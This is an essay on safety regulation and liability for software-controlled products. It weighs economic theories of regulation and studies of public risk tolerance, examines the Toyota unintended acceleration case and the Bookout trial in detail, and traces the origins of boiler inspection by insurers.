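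App makers fit the theory worst. It favours rules where the threat of lawsuits is weak, but consumer software long faced little of either. Low expected harm explains this for a photo editor, and the cost of checking millions of apps explains some of the other cases. Neither explains why courts convicted people on the evidence of accounting software that no safety authority had examined. Software makers could also escape lawsuits partly because courts enforced their licences. The chance of a lawsuit therefore depends partly on what lawmakers and courts choose, and the EU's new liability directive is meant to raise it.

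Shavell considered the division between liability and regulation broadly sensible as it stood in 1983. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give a different reason for safety rules. Courts make mistakes, and a company that can't predict their verdicts may abandon a useful product. Standards set in advance reduce that risk, especially if complying reduces or removes a company's penalties. This would help explain why carmakers adopt ISO 26262 voluntarily. It also means a company can want regulation out of self-interest.

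### Do companies get the rules they want?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler adopted the economist Mancur Olson's conclusion that compact groups of producers organise more successfully than scattered consumers. Suppose a certification rule raises prices by 5 euros for each of ten million buyers, and five established makers share the proceeds equally. Each maker gains 10 million euros, enough to pay for many lobbyists, while each buyer loses too little to spend an afternoon opposing the rule.

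Stigler expected companies to prefer barriers against new rivals over cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. Certification can work as a barrier. An assessment that costs 500,000 euros comes to 50 cents per unit for a maker that sells a million units, and 500 euros per unit for one that sells a thousand.

Stigler's main evidence was state weight limits on trucks. In the early 1930s trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways, and every American state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck that served one railway station to carry 14,000 pounds, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Concern about road damage can't explain that difference. Across the 48 states, Stigler found higher limits for four-wheeled trucks where farms had more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (so that trucks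 competed less) and where more of the roads had good surfaces. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheeled trucks.

This doesn't prove the case, as Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Thinly populated states tend to have long railway hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a government that cared only about the public might have chosen much the same limits.

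Who writes a safety standard is also weak evidence for or against industry control. Industry control could explain why engineers from the regulated companies sit on the committees that write the standards, but so could their expertise. These engineers know the risks best, so even a government with no interest in pleasing companies might want them there.

Better evidence against Stigler would be a costly rule that passed despite an industry's opposition and gave that industry no protection from new competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese point to the consumer and environmental rules that American industries resisted. They also cite the deregulation of airlines and trucking in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which removed the barriers that Stigler expected companies to keep. Another test is whether one company faces different demands for different products. Apple needed authorisation for the heart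 monitor on its watch but not for the step counter. Its political influence was the same in both cases, so influence alone can't explain the difference.

The theory can also fit any rule if a strict one counts as a barrier to newcomers and a lax one as a favour to the industry. Anyone testing it therefore has to say beforehand which companies would gain. Evidence of lobbying, such as European machine builders' lobbying over AI rules, isn't enough to confirm the theory, because companies also lobby for things they don't get. The largest companies don't always benefit most, either. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent.

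A milder version of Stigler's claim seems more useful for certification. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman revised it. Proof that a new drug is safe and effective may well benefit patients, but large established companies can afford it far more easily than small innovators. On this view, finding that a safety rule helps big companies doesn't show that safety was a pretext. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) similarly concludes that political distortion makes regulation worse than the original problem in some cases but not all.

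### The risks people accept and the risks they fear

Public attitudes might matter more than either legal theory or lobbying. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to infer these attitudes from accident statistics. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with monetary benefit for activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities by what people spent on them, and of involuntary activities by what they added to people's income. People appeared to accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones.

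If that held generally, it would support the idea that pedestrians are owed more proof than drivers. But Starr assumed that people have accepted the risks they live with, when they may not know about those risks or may have no affordable alternative. Voluntary and involuntary risks also differ in other ways, such as the number of people endangered, which is usually one for a skier and a whole town for a failing dam. Starr counted only deaths, and described this as the first phase of a fuller study.

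In *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's results, Otway and Cohen (1975) note that researchers can also study these preferences with psychological surveys. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published such a survey in 1978. They asked 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, or their spouses, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how safe each should be. The respondents thought most of the risks were too high, which undercuts Starr's assumption that existing risks are acceptable.

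They also rated nine features of each risk, including whether people chose it, understood it or could control it. Two dimensions explained most of the differences. In later studies with more hazards and 18 features, Slovic described the main dimensions as dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a hazard that seems uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many at once. An unfamiliar hazard is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Dread included being exposed without a choice, so Starr's distinction became one of its several components.

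Dread would explain why one aircraft crash causes more alarm than the same number of deaths on the roads, but the survey rankings fit less well. The League's members and spouses ranked nuclear power first among the 30 risks, motor vehicles second, commercial aviation 17th and home appliances 29th. If perceived risk set the demand for proof, carmakers would have to prove more than aircraft makers. However, the respondents were judging aviation after decades of strict certification, which may be why they thought it fairly safe. The survey can't separate the effect of certification from their view of the underlying risk. A few dozen people from one university town are also a poor sample of the public, and they could ask for more safety without giving anything up.

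### What a year of life costs

Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published economic analyses of measures to prevent early deaths in the United States, from vaccinations to factory emission controls. Of about 1,200 documents, 229 met their criteria, and these covered 587 interventions. They calculated the net cost per year of life saved for each intervention, adjusting the original estimates where they could to make them comparable. The median was $42,000 in 1993 prices. The medians for proposed regulations varied widely by agency.

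| US agency | Field | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | Aircraft | $23,000 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Household products | $68,000 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Cars | $78,000 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Workplaces | $88,000 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Pollution | $7,600,000 |

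The costs of rules from the agencies for aircraft, household products, cars and workplaces are within a factor of four of one another. Aviation has the strictest certification and the cheapest rules, which counts against the idea that its regulators simply ignore cost. But the aviation measures in the study were things like fire-resistant seat cushions. The study didn't include the cost of producing evidence that flight software is correct, so it doesn't show whether that evidence is worth the cost.

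Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, criticizes the researchers for including any intervention with published cost and benefit figures, whether or not anyone had adopted it. Nine of the ten most expensive measures concerned toxic substances, and no agency put any of those nine into effect. The most expensive, a limit on chloroform from paper mills at 99 billion dollars per year of life saved, was never formally proposed. The EPA's median cost therefore partly reflects measures that the agency rejected, often because they cost too much.

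Cost estimates for some measures vary widely. One analyst put arsenic controls at glass plants at $2.3 million per year of life saved, and another put them at $51 million. Since two estimates of the same measure can differ more than twentyfold, the fourfold range among the first four agencies looks like noise. But that difference is too small to explain why the EPA's median is 330 times the aviation agency's.

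Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, also objects that the researchers counted only deaths. This matters a lot for machinery, because a guard that saves a worker's hand adds no years of life. The researchers also discounted future years by 5 percent annually, so if a measure saves a 35-year-old who then lives another 42 years, the last of those years counts as about an eighth of a year. This discounting makes protection against slow diseases such as cancer look expensive compared with protection against crashes.

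Heinzerling's most damaging criticism concerns a follow-up study of 185 interventions. In it, Tammy Tengs and John Graham, a co-author of the original study, calculated that the same money, better spent, could save another 60,200 lives a year. The EPA had carried out only 11 of the 90 environmental measures they included, and the other 79 never took effect. Tengs later testified that the study treated only 20 of all 185 interventions as not implemented, so it must have counted spending on at least 59 of those 79, money that was not available to redirect. Heinzerling was hardly neutral, having opposed Graham's appointment to run the White House office that reviews regulations, but public records show which rules existed. The error affects the estimate of lives saved more than the agency medians.

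Later comparisons found a similar pattern. Dini's *Cost-effectiveness of Life-saving Interventions* (1998), a column in a metal-finishing trade magazine that was openly hostile to the EPA, describes a 1997 Swedish study of 165 interventions by Ramsberg and Sjöberg. Costs in Sweden and the United States were broadly alike, except that controlling toxic substances cost much more in the United States. In 2003 John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, reviewed 76 federal rules and found that rules against accidents generally cost far less per life saved than rules against cancer. These studies compare safety measures, and none estimates the cost of outside checking.

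### How much safer should an automated car be?

People can say how safe they want automated cars to be before the rules are settled. In a 2018 study, Liu and colleagues asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, some for self-driving vehicles and the others for vehicles with human drivers. Respondents would tolerate self-driving vehicles if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. For half of the respondents to accept the risk of self-driving vehicles readily, it had to be about a hundredth of the existing traffic risk.

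Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan found similarly extreme demands in 2021, in three studies with 4,566 participants. One reason was that most people think they drive better than average, so a car as safe as the average driver seems less safe to them than driving themselves. More recent polls mostly measure trust. In early 2025, 13 percent of American drivers told AAA, the motoring association, that they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one.

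By the spring of 2025, however, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was selling more than 250,000 rides a week. The ride figures are a revealed preference of the kind Starr used, and they have the same gap, because they reflect the choices of passengers but not those of the pedestrians around them, who had not chosen to be involved.

A company could not prove that its cars were as safe as Liu's respondents wanted without first putting large numbers of them on the road. About one person dies for every 74 million miles driven on American roads. By the same arithmetic as for test hours, a company would need about 222 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse than this. It would need about a billion to show that they are 4.5 times as safe, and about 22 billion to show that they are 100 times as safe. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, so the lowest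 of these figures looks attainable, although Waymo changed its software many times over those miles.

Some researchers would accept a much lower safety standard than the public asks for. Kalra and Groves, of the research organisation RAND, argued in 2017 for allowing automated cars on the road once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If such cars did a quarter of the driving, they would prevent roughly 1,000 of those deaths a year, so waiting five years for a better car would mean about 5,000 more deaths. A single target is also practical because anyone can check a company against it, and the company can't switch to whichever measure makes it look best.

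In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, agree that automated cars should do less harm overall than human drivers, but argue that this is not enough. They first point out that the comparison depends on where the cars drive. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a robotaxi that keeps to easy roads could look five times as safe as the average driver without driving any better.

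Differences in equipment can also distort crash comparisons. If a new car with automatic emergency braking and an automated driving feature crashes less than the average car on the road, which is older and has neither, the braking may account for the entire difference. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature crashed an estimated 11 percent more often with it on than with it off, although their cars still crashed much less often than the national fleet.

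Koopman and Widen's central objection is about who gets hurt. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept that. A more realistic case is a car that protects its passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk. Koopman and Widen would also hold a computer to the standard of care that applies to a human driver. In court, an otherwise perfect record doesn't excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills someone, and they see no reason to excuse a manufacturer because its fleet saves lives elsewhere.

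Someone who counts only lives can reply that every extra condition does some harm. If fixing the school-bus problem delays the cars by a year, more people die that year, most of them in ordinary crashes that attract no attention. Koopman and Widen accept that avoiding such shifts in risk may limit the benefit. Their answer is largely about what the public will tolerate, so it is better evidence of what regulators will demand than of what they should demand.

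Koopman and Widen's most practical argument is that early decisions need evidence other than death rates, which take too many miles of driving to measure. They want makers to follow the industry's own standards, including ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of automated products. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, so he is partly recommending his own work, but that doesn't affect the statistical problem.

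American regulators already act on specific behaviour without waiting for crash totals. In 2022 Tesla recalled cars whose software let them roll slowly through stop signs, although it knew of no crash this had caused.

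## The Toyota unintended acceleration case

NHTSA did not need a crash to act on Teslas rolling through stop signs, because anyone could see them do it. Toyota's case was much harder because no investigator found a car that would repeat a large, unexplained acceleration, although about 3,000 people told the agency between 2000 and 2010 that a Toyota had sped up on its own. NASA engineers and an Oklahoma jury both considered the throttle software of the 2005 Camry but reached different conclusions.

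### From complaints to recalls

Complaints of unintended acceleration predate electronic throttles. *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, a chapter in a 2012 report by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, describes the case of the Audi 5000 in the 1980s, for which NHTSA calculated 556 complaints per 100,000 cars, against an average of 28 for all cars. Many drivers said the engine had raced and the brakes had failed at the same time. Investigators could find no combination of faults that would cause both without leaving a trace, so they concluded that the drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

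In the 1990s, many carmakers added an interlock that keeps the car in park until the driver presses the brake. Reports of unintended acceleration in parking lots and driveways then fell substantially. An interlock doesn't repair a faulty engine, so this is good evidence that many of those drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

Toyota gave the Camry an electronic throttle in the 2002 model year. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) lists the first recall in September 2007, for floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal. On 28 August 2009, a Toyota-built Lexus reached more than 100 miles per hour near San Diego and crashed while one of its passengers was on the phone to the emergency services. The crash killed off-duty highway patrol officer Mark Saylor and his three passengers. Investigators blamed a floor mat of the wrong type, and damage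 to the brakes showed that Saylor had braked long and hard.

Toyota widened the mat recall that autumn. In January 2010 it began recalling cars whose pedals could stick and stopped selling about half its models until it could repair them. Its president testified before Congress in February. The two recalls eventually covered nearly 8 million vehicles in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

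In May 2010, CBS reported in a headline that unintended acceleration in Toyotas had killed 89 people. That figure came from complaints to NHTSA, not confirmed cases. Any owner can file a complaint about a crash or an injury, and it records what somebody believes happened. By August 2010, NHTSA had traced only one of the fatal crashes to a vehicle defect, the one that killed Saylor and his passengers. The true total is unknown, because a software fault might leave no evidence.

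### How the throttle could stick open

In an older car, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. In the Camry, two sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer calculates how far to open the throttle, and a motor moves it. A second chip monitors the computer's main processor.

The main processor takes turns running 24 programs, called tasks. One of them, known publicly only as Task X, calculates the throttle angle about every 8 milliseconds. Two experts for the plaintiffs in the Oklahoma trial, Philip Koopman and the software consultant Michael Barr, said the throttle could stick open as follows.

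1. One bit in memory changes. The operating system keeps a table with one bit for each task, and if a task's bit changes from 1 to 0, the task stops running. Radiation can flip a bit, and so can a bug that writes data to the wrong place.
2. Task X stops. Nothing recalculates the throttle angle, but another part of the software keeps the throttle at the last value.
3. The watchdog does not react. This timer restarts the processor unless the software keeps resetting it, but in the Camry a separate routine resets it whether or not Task X is running.
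4. Most of the fail-safes stop too, because they are part of Task X.
5. The monitor chip notices the problem only when the driver presses or releases the brake. It then sets the throttle to idle within about 0.2 seconds and stalls the engine about 3 seconds later. If the driver's foot was already on the brake when Task X stopped, the driver may have to lift it completely.
6. A driver who pumps the brake with the throttle wide open uses up the vacuum that powers the brake assistance. In NHTSA's tests, holding a car against full throttle then took an average of 175 pounds of force on the pedal. With the vacuum intact it took between 15 and 44.

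*Toyota's killer firmware*, an article in the electronics magazine EDN, reports that a single software task handles all five fail-safe modes NASA described, from limiting the throttle to shutting off the engine. If that task stops running, the monitor chip is the main remaining defence.

Barr's side demonstrated part of this sequence by flipping a bit in a Camry on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car's wheels turn while the car stays in place. The cruise control was set to 68 miles per hour, but the car passed 90, and for 30 seconds no fail-safe acted. The test showed that a dead task can defeat the fail-safes in some conditions, but it didn't measure how often bits flip on the road. In *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a discussion among safety engineers, one participant called the result a bug that Toyota should fix, but found it very hard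 to connect with the Oklahoma crash.

### What NASA found and could not rule out

In 2010, NHTSA asked NASA to find out whether Toyota's electronics could cause unintended acceleration. The team had access to the designs, Toyota's engineers and the main processor's source code, which was more than 280,000 lines long. It also examined six cars that NHTSA had bought from people who complained. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) reports the results.

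The complaints gave little evidence that electronics were to blame. Of 426,911 complaints to NHTSA between 2000 and 2010, experts classified 9,698 as unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those concerned Toyotas. These complaints did not rise consistently when Toyota introduced electronic throttles, but they rose with publicity. Many Camry owners, like Audi drivers before them, described a car that surged at parking speed while the brakes seemed useless. NASA found no electrical path by which the throttle system could disable the brakes.

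NASA's engineers did find faults, including a tin whisker (a hair-thin crystal that sometimes grows out of tin plating) that had partly short-circuited the two position sensors in one complainant's pedal. Under certain conditions, a single such failure could make the throttle jump to 15 degrees, but releasing the pedal or braking would overcome it. The serious complaints implied an opening of more than 25 degrees. NASA could construct only two hypothetical causes that could open the throttle that far without leaving an error code. One was a pair of precisely matched electrical faults in the pedal. Such faults should usually leave a trail of error codes, but Toyota's warranty repairs did not show one.

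The other hypothetical cause was a software malfunction that opened the throttle, left fuel and ignition working normally and went undetected by the monitor. The team searched the code for a path that would cause this and found none. Strong electromagnetic interference made some of the cars slow down or stall, but none accelerated.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings. It also wrote that the lack of proof against the system "does not vindicate" it, since no reasonable amount of testing can show that a modern car's software has no errors. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood made a much stronger claim when the government released the report on 8 February 2011. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas," he said, adding "Period", according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers See Flaws in Government Report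 Finding No Electronic Problems in Toyotas*.

Toyota reported about 11 million hours of software testing on separate modules and 35 million miles of testing on complete systems. Even if all 11 million hours had been normal driving without a dangerous failure, Toyota could have claimed with 95 percent confidence, by the rule used for driverless cars, only that such failures happened less than once in 3.7 million hours. Koopman estimates that one year's production of Camrys, about 430,000 cars, drives 157 million hours a year. At that limit, those cars could have had 43 dangerous failures a year.

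Koopman also points to gaps in what NASA examined. NASA's reports analyse the main processor's software but not the monitor chip's. Its engineers also thought the 2005 Camry had memory that corrects flipped bits, apparently because Toyota had said so, but the car did not have it. This matters because the alleged failure begins with a flipped bit.

NASA states that the study also did not evaluate Toyota's standards and processes for managing hazards, which are the main subject of functional safety standards. NASA searched the finished product for a fault that would explain the complaints. An aviation authority would have reviewed the development process while it was under way, and the manufacturer would have had the burden of proof.

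NHTSA's burden of proof was almost the reverse. The National Academies explain that to establish a safety defect, the agency must prove that a substantial number of failures have happened or are likely, and that they create an unreasonable risk. NHTSA did not consider it part of its mission to check whether a system could fail dangerously, which the committee calls "prove out". Its investigators had always relied on physical evidence, such as a frayed cable or a bent pedal. That works well for mechanical faults, but software may behave normally again after a restart. Because NHTSA had to prove a defect, missing evidence counted in Toyota's favour.

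### The Bookout trial

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in a 2005 Camry when, by her account, the car would not stop. The crash seriously injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Neither the mat recall nor the pedal recall covered that model year, so the main question at the October 2013 trial was whether the software or the driver had caused the crash.

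Koopman, who had not seen the source code, testified about the system's architecture and how Toyota had developed it. Both pedal sensors sent their signals through the same input circuit on one chip, so one fault there could corrupt both readings. The function that calculated the throttle angle was about 1,300 lines long and had no test plan of its own. Toyota reviewed only some modules, informally, and had no system for tracking bugs. MISRA, a car industry body, had published guidelines in 1994 that graded software by integrity level, but Toyota did not claim to follow them. An internal email from 2007 described fail-safe technology as "not part of the Toyota's engineering division's DNA".

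Barr had examined the code, and his team counted about 80,000 violations of MISRA's separate rules for C programming. He told the jury that the death of Task X had more likely than not caused the crash, possibly together with the failure of other tasks. *Embedded Expert* (2013), a trade article, reports that he rejected the idea that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

Toyota's lawyer argued that she had done that and had noticed too late. According to Koopman's summary, Toyota's software expert, from the engineering consultancy Exponent, said that no realistic fault explained this crash and that the fail-safes would have caught any realistic failure. Toyota could also cite ten months of work by NASA that had not produced the alleged failure.

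The plaintiffs relied partly on 150 feet of skid marks, which they took as evidence that the brakes had been working against an open throttle. Skid marks can show that a wheel was braking, but not why the throttle was open. The car's crash recorder could not show why either, because according to NASA, the recorder in the 2005 Camry stores nothing from before a crash.

On 24 October 2013, the jury awarded 1.5 million dollars to Bookout and 1.5 million to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" for the rights of others, which allowed punitive damages. Toyota settled before the jury could set them (Bagnara, 2021, *On the Toyota UA Case and Liability*), and soon afterwards began trying to settle about 300 other injury cases.

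### Did the jury get it wrong?

David Cummings, a software engineer, published an analysis of the case in a peer-reviewed IEEE magazine in December 2016 and returned to the subject a year later. In *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict*, Cummings (2017) calls the theory that Barr presented technically flawed and not credible.

His main objection is that Bookout could have stopped the car whichever pedal her foot was on when Task X stopped. She had braked to leave the highway, and both sides placed the start of the acceleration on the exit ramp. If her foot was on the brake, she had already released the accelerator. Task X runs every few milliseconds, so it would have set the throttle to idle before her foot reached the brake, and the throttle would have stayed there when the task stopped. If her foot was still on the accelerator, the throttle could have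 stuck open, but pressing the brake would then have triggered the monitor chip's check, which would have closed the throttle.

Barr gave the jury another version, in which corrupted memory also replaced the stored throttle angle with a large value. Cummings replies that Barr identified no bug that would do this and no evidence that it had happened. This version needs either two separate errors or one that spread to exactly the two places needed. Barr also testified that the monitor's check was unreliable, but gave the jury no specific reasons. In the tests he discussed, the check had worked when the driver moved from the accelerator to the brake.

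This is a serious objection, and Barr's testimony does not fully answer it. But Cummings worked from the public trial materials and had never seen Toyota's code. Several carmakers also hired his company after he reviewed the trial. Koopman and Barr had their own stake, since they had testified for the plaintiffs.

Cummings's criticism of the evidence on code quality is less convincing. Koopman had told the jury that Toyota's roughly 10,000 global variables, which any part of a program can change, were a sign of poor software, and that the academic ideal was zero. Cummings found 68 global variables in 8,552 lines of a program from Koopman's own university project, a rate of about 8,000 per million lines. The trial's figure for Toyota's code was a million lines, but NASA counted a little over 280,000. On NASA's count, Toyota had more than four times as many global variables per line as Koopman's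 project, though the two counts may treat comments differently. Koopman's program was also a research tool that didn't control a car.

Koopman's estimate of random faults is open to question too. He took a rate of one hardware fault per chip every 100,000 hours and assumed that 2 percent of them were dangerous:

157,000,000 hours ÷ 100,000 × 0.02 ≈ 31 dangerous faults a year

That is one every 12 days among the Camrys built in a single year. According to NASA, drivers of all makes reported unintended acceleration at a rate of about one per 100,000 vehicles a year. At that rate, a fleet of that size would produce roughly four reports a year. The two figures can both be right if fail-safes catch most dangerous faults, if most faults have other effects, or if many drivers never complain, so the 31 faults are not necessarily 31 runaway cars.

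In *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case* (2017), a discussion on a system safety mailing list, one engineer replied to Cummings that Toyota had had every opportunity to challenge the experts in court. That is true, but a weak defence by Toyota's lawyers is poor evidence about what happened inside a processor. Toyota's decision to settle is also poor evidence, since a company may pay to avoid punitive damages even if it believes its product was sound.

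The cause of the crash remains unproved. The plaintiffs showed that the design had weaknesses and that a dead task could defeat some fail-safes. They had no direct evidence that Task X died in Bookout's car, and Toyota had no direct evidence that she pressed the wrong pedal. A participant in *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota* (2013), another exchange on the same mailing list, reached much the same view within weeks of the verdict. A civil jury still has to decide, but it only has to find one explanation more likely than not.

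### A federal court on missing evidence

Earlier that month, a federal court in California had considered how specific the proof must be. In *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (2013), the estate of Ida Starr St. John was suing over the crash of another 2005 Camry. St. John had testified that the car accelerated when she took her foot off the brake and that the brakes then failed to stop it.

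The judge refused to let an expert tell the jury about a specific "full-throttle bug", because the expert could have tested the theory and had not. He also excluded several opinions on the ultimate cause. He dismissed the claims of negligence and faulty manufacture but let the claims about defective design and inadequate warnings go to trial. Under Georgia law, which governed the case, the estate did not have to identify one precise defect if the evidence pointed to a malfunction and the car could not record its own failures. Departures from coding standards and the availability of safer designs could count as evidence.

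No jury heard the St. John case, since Toyota was soon settling such claims. The lack of a trace had worked in Toyota's favour when NHTSA looked for a defect, but in this case the car's inability to record a failure helped the plaintiff win the right to a trial. The ruling matters for certification because it gives a company facing that rule a reason to keep better records, both in the car and during development.

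### What Toyota paid for

In March 2014, Toyota admitted that it had misled American consumers about two problems, floor mats that trapped pedals and pedals that stuck. Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case for three years in return for a 1.2-billion-dollar penalty and an independent review of the company's safety processes. Koopman, who had every reason to emphasise software, says plainly that the penalty concerned only the mats and pedals. Articles about software quality often wrongly cite it as a penalty for bad code.

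| Date | Payment | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | $1.6 billion | Owners' claims of economic loss, which Toyota denied |
| October 2013 | $3 million, plus a settlement on punitive damages | The Bookout crash, which the jury blamed on the throttle system |
| From late 2013 | Mostly undisclosed | Several hundred other claims for deaths and injuries |
| March 2014 | $1.2 billion | Misleading statements about mats and pedals |

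Only the 3 million dollar award followed a finding about software. The threat of more such verdicts probably influenced the later settlements, but those did not establish what caused the acceleration.

### What changed afterwards

On the day the NASA report came out, NHTSA's administrator said the agency could take several actions based on the findings (Strickland, 2011, in *NASA Report on Unintended Acceleration in Toyota Vehicles*). In April 2012, NHTSA proposed to require a brake-throttle override in cars with electronic throttles. The override cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake while the accelerator is down, so it helps when a floor mat has trapped the accelerator. The proposal never became a binding rule, but Toyota and other carmakers fitted the override voluntarily.

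The override would have been easy to check on a test track, by holding the accelerator down and measuring the stopping distance. But according to Koopman, Toyota put the override of the 2010 Camry inside Task X. If that task died, the override would stop working too. A car could therefore have passed the test and still been vulnerable to the failure that Barr described.

The National Academies committee accepted NHTSA's decision to close its investigation of the Toyota throttle, but was troubled that the agency could not answer questions about electronics convincingly. It advised NHTSA to learn more about how manufacturers assure the safety of their electronics, take part in the industry's work on standards, set up a standing panel of technical advisers, and make crash recorders common in new cars. It did not recommend aviation-style approval, which would have been a fundamental change and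 required far more staff and money. However, it thought increasingly autonomous vehicles might one day justify a more hands-on approach.

NHTSA has researched some of these issues. Its *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* examines an electronic throttle of the kind at issue, but the study imposes no requirements on carmakers. The United States still has no general federal standard for how carmakers develop safety-critical software, and carmakers still certify their own cars. Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that the rules placed no meaningful limits on companies developing fully autonomous vehicles.

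Toyota said that it had changed its corporate structure and its internal safety controls. The blog post *Not To Pick On Toyota* (2019) argues that costs of several billion dollars probably motivated much better engineering. That seems likely, but no public audit has compared Toyota's software before and after. The industry published ISO 26262 in November 2011, after years of drafting and two years before the verdict, so the trial can't explain why the standard exists, though it may have given carmakers another reason to follow it.

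### Which explanations the case supports

Liability had a real effect, but it came late. Toyota could afford to pay for the harm its cars did, so in Shavell's model the weak point was the chance that victims would sue successfully. That chance is low when a software fault leaves no trace, because the fault looks like driver error. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr said that the Oklahoma jury was the first to hear any evidence about defects in Toyota's software. Toyota had designed the 2005 system years earlier, when the risk of a successful suit must have looked small. For liability to make companies produce evidence before a product goes on sale, victims need a way to find out what the software did.

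The case also supports the explanation based on measurability. NHTSA proposed a rule for a function it could test on a track, but not for the development process, whose effect on safety nobody could measure. Other industries regulate the process anyway, so NHTSA's decision not to do so reflected a choice as well as a technical limit.

The accidents and public anger led to hearings, enormous recalls and a NASA investigation, but not to a federal requirement that manufacturers prove their throttle software was safe. One reason may be that the only confirmed causes were mechanical, such as floor mats that trapped the pedal, which made the case for regulating software weak.

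There is also some evidence of company influence. In an internal presentation from July 2009, which Congress later made public, Toyota staff claimed to have saved $100 million by negotiating a limited recall of floor mats in 2007. That claim concerns how NHTSA handled one defect, and it doesn't show that carmakers blocked a software standard.

Nobody can tell from this case whether Toyota's software was unusually bad. NASA and Barr's team read its code because the company was in the middle of a scandal, and no one has published a comparable examination of its competitors' throttle software from the same years.

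## How inspection of boilers, machines, cars and aircraft began

By 1926, boilers and factory machines had inspectors, many of whom worked for insurers. That year Congress made the government responsible for certifying aircraft before airlines could fly them between states. In 1966 it set up a system in which carmakers certify their own cars, which later left NHTSA to prove a defect in Toyota's cars. The four histories differ in who lost money when something went wrong and whether those people could insist on proof of safety beforehand.

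### Boilers

If the shell of a steam boiler tears, the hot water inside flashes into steam and can throw the boiler through a wall. Such explosions occurred almost once every four days in the United States during the 1850s, according to Munich Re's company history, *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. Many people called them acts of God. Factory owners expected to lose a boiler and one or two workers now and then.

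Owners bore the loss of a wrecked building themselves, but they rarely had to compensate the workers' families. An employer could usually defeat a claim by showing that the worker had been careless, had accepted a known danger or had been harmed by a colleague's mistake.

The members of the Polytechnic Club, a discussion group in Hartford, Connecticut, thought that boiler explosions had ordinary causes, such as corroded plates and stuck safety valves, which an inspector could find. Some of them founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in June 1866. It inspected the boilers it insured, as an association in Manchester, England, had been doing for its members since the 1850s. By 1869 it had 2,500 boilers under its care, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. When a plate ruptured on one of them in Providence, an inspector went there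 at once and the company paid for the repair.

Insurers knew more about the risk than their customers did, because a company that insured thousands of boilers could compare failures every month, while a mill owner might see one explosion in a lifetime. Insurers also paid for the damage, so they saved money when an inspection prevented an explosion. An early actuarial paper, *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, explains that inspection reduced claims relative to premiums, and that cutting inspection spending sharply risked a disproportionate rise in claims. In 1915, inspectors found 26,808 cases of sediment or loose scale, which can keep water away from a boiler plate so that it overheats and weakens.

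According to Munich Re's *The history of HSB*, the company's "Hartford Standards" soon became the usual specifications for building and maintaining boilers. A private insurer was therefore setting design requirements about 40 years before any state had a detailed boiler code.

The accident figures don't show how well the insurer's inspections worked. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, cites the insurer's records of 170 explosions, 259 deaths and 555 injuries in the previous year. There was about one explosion every two days, roughly twice the rate of the 1850s. But the country had many more boilers by 1880, and probably better records, so the risk per boiler may have fallen. Figures for insured boilers alone would not show whether the inspections worked either. An insurer can turn away bad boilers, so its customers would have fewer explosions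 even if the inspections prevented none.

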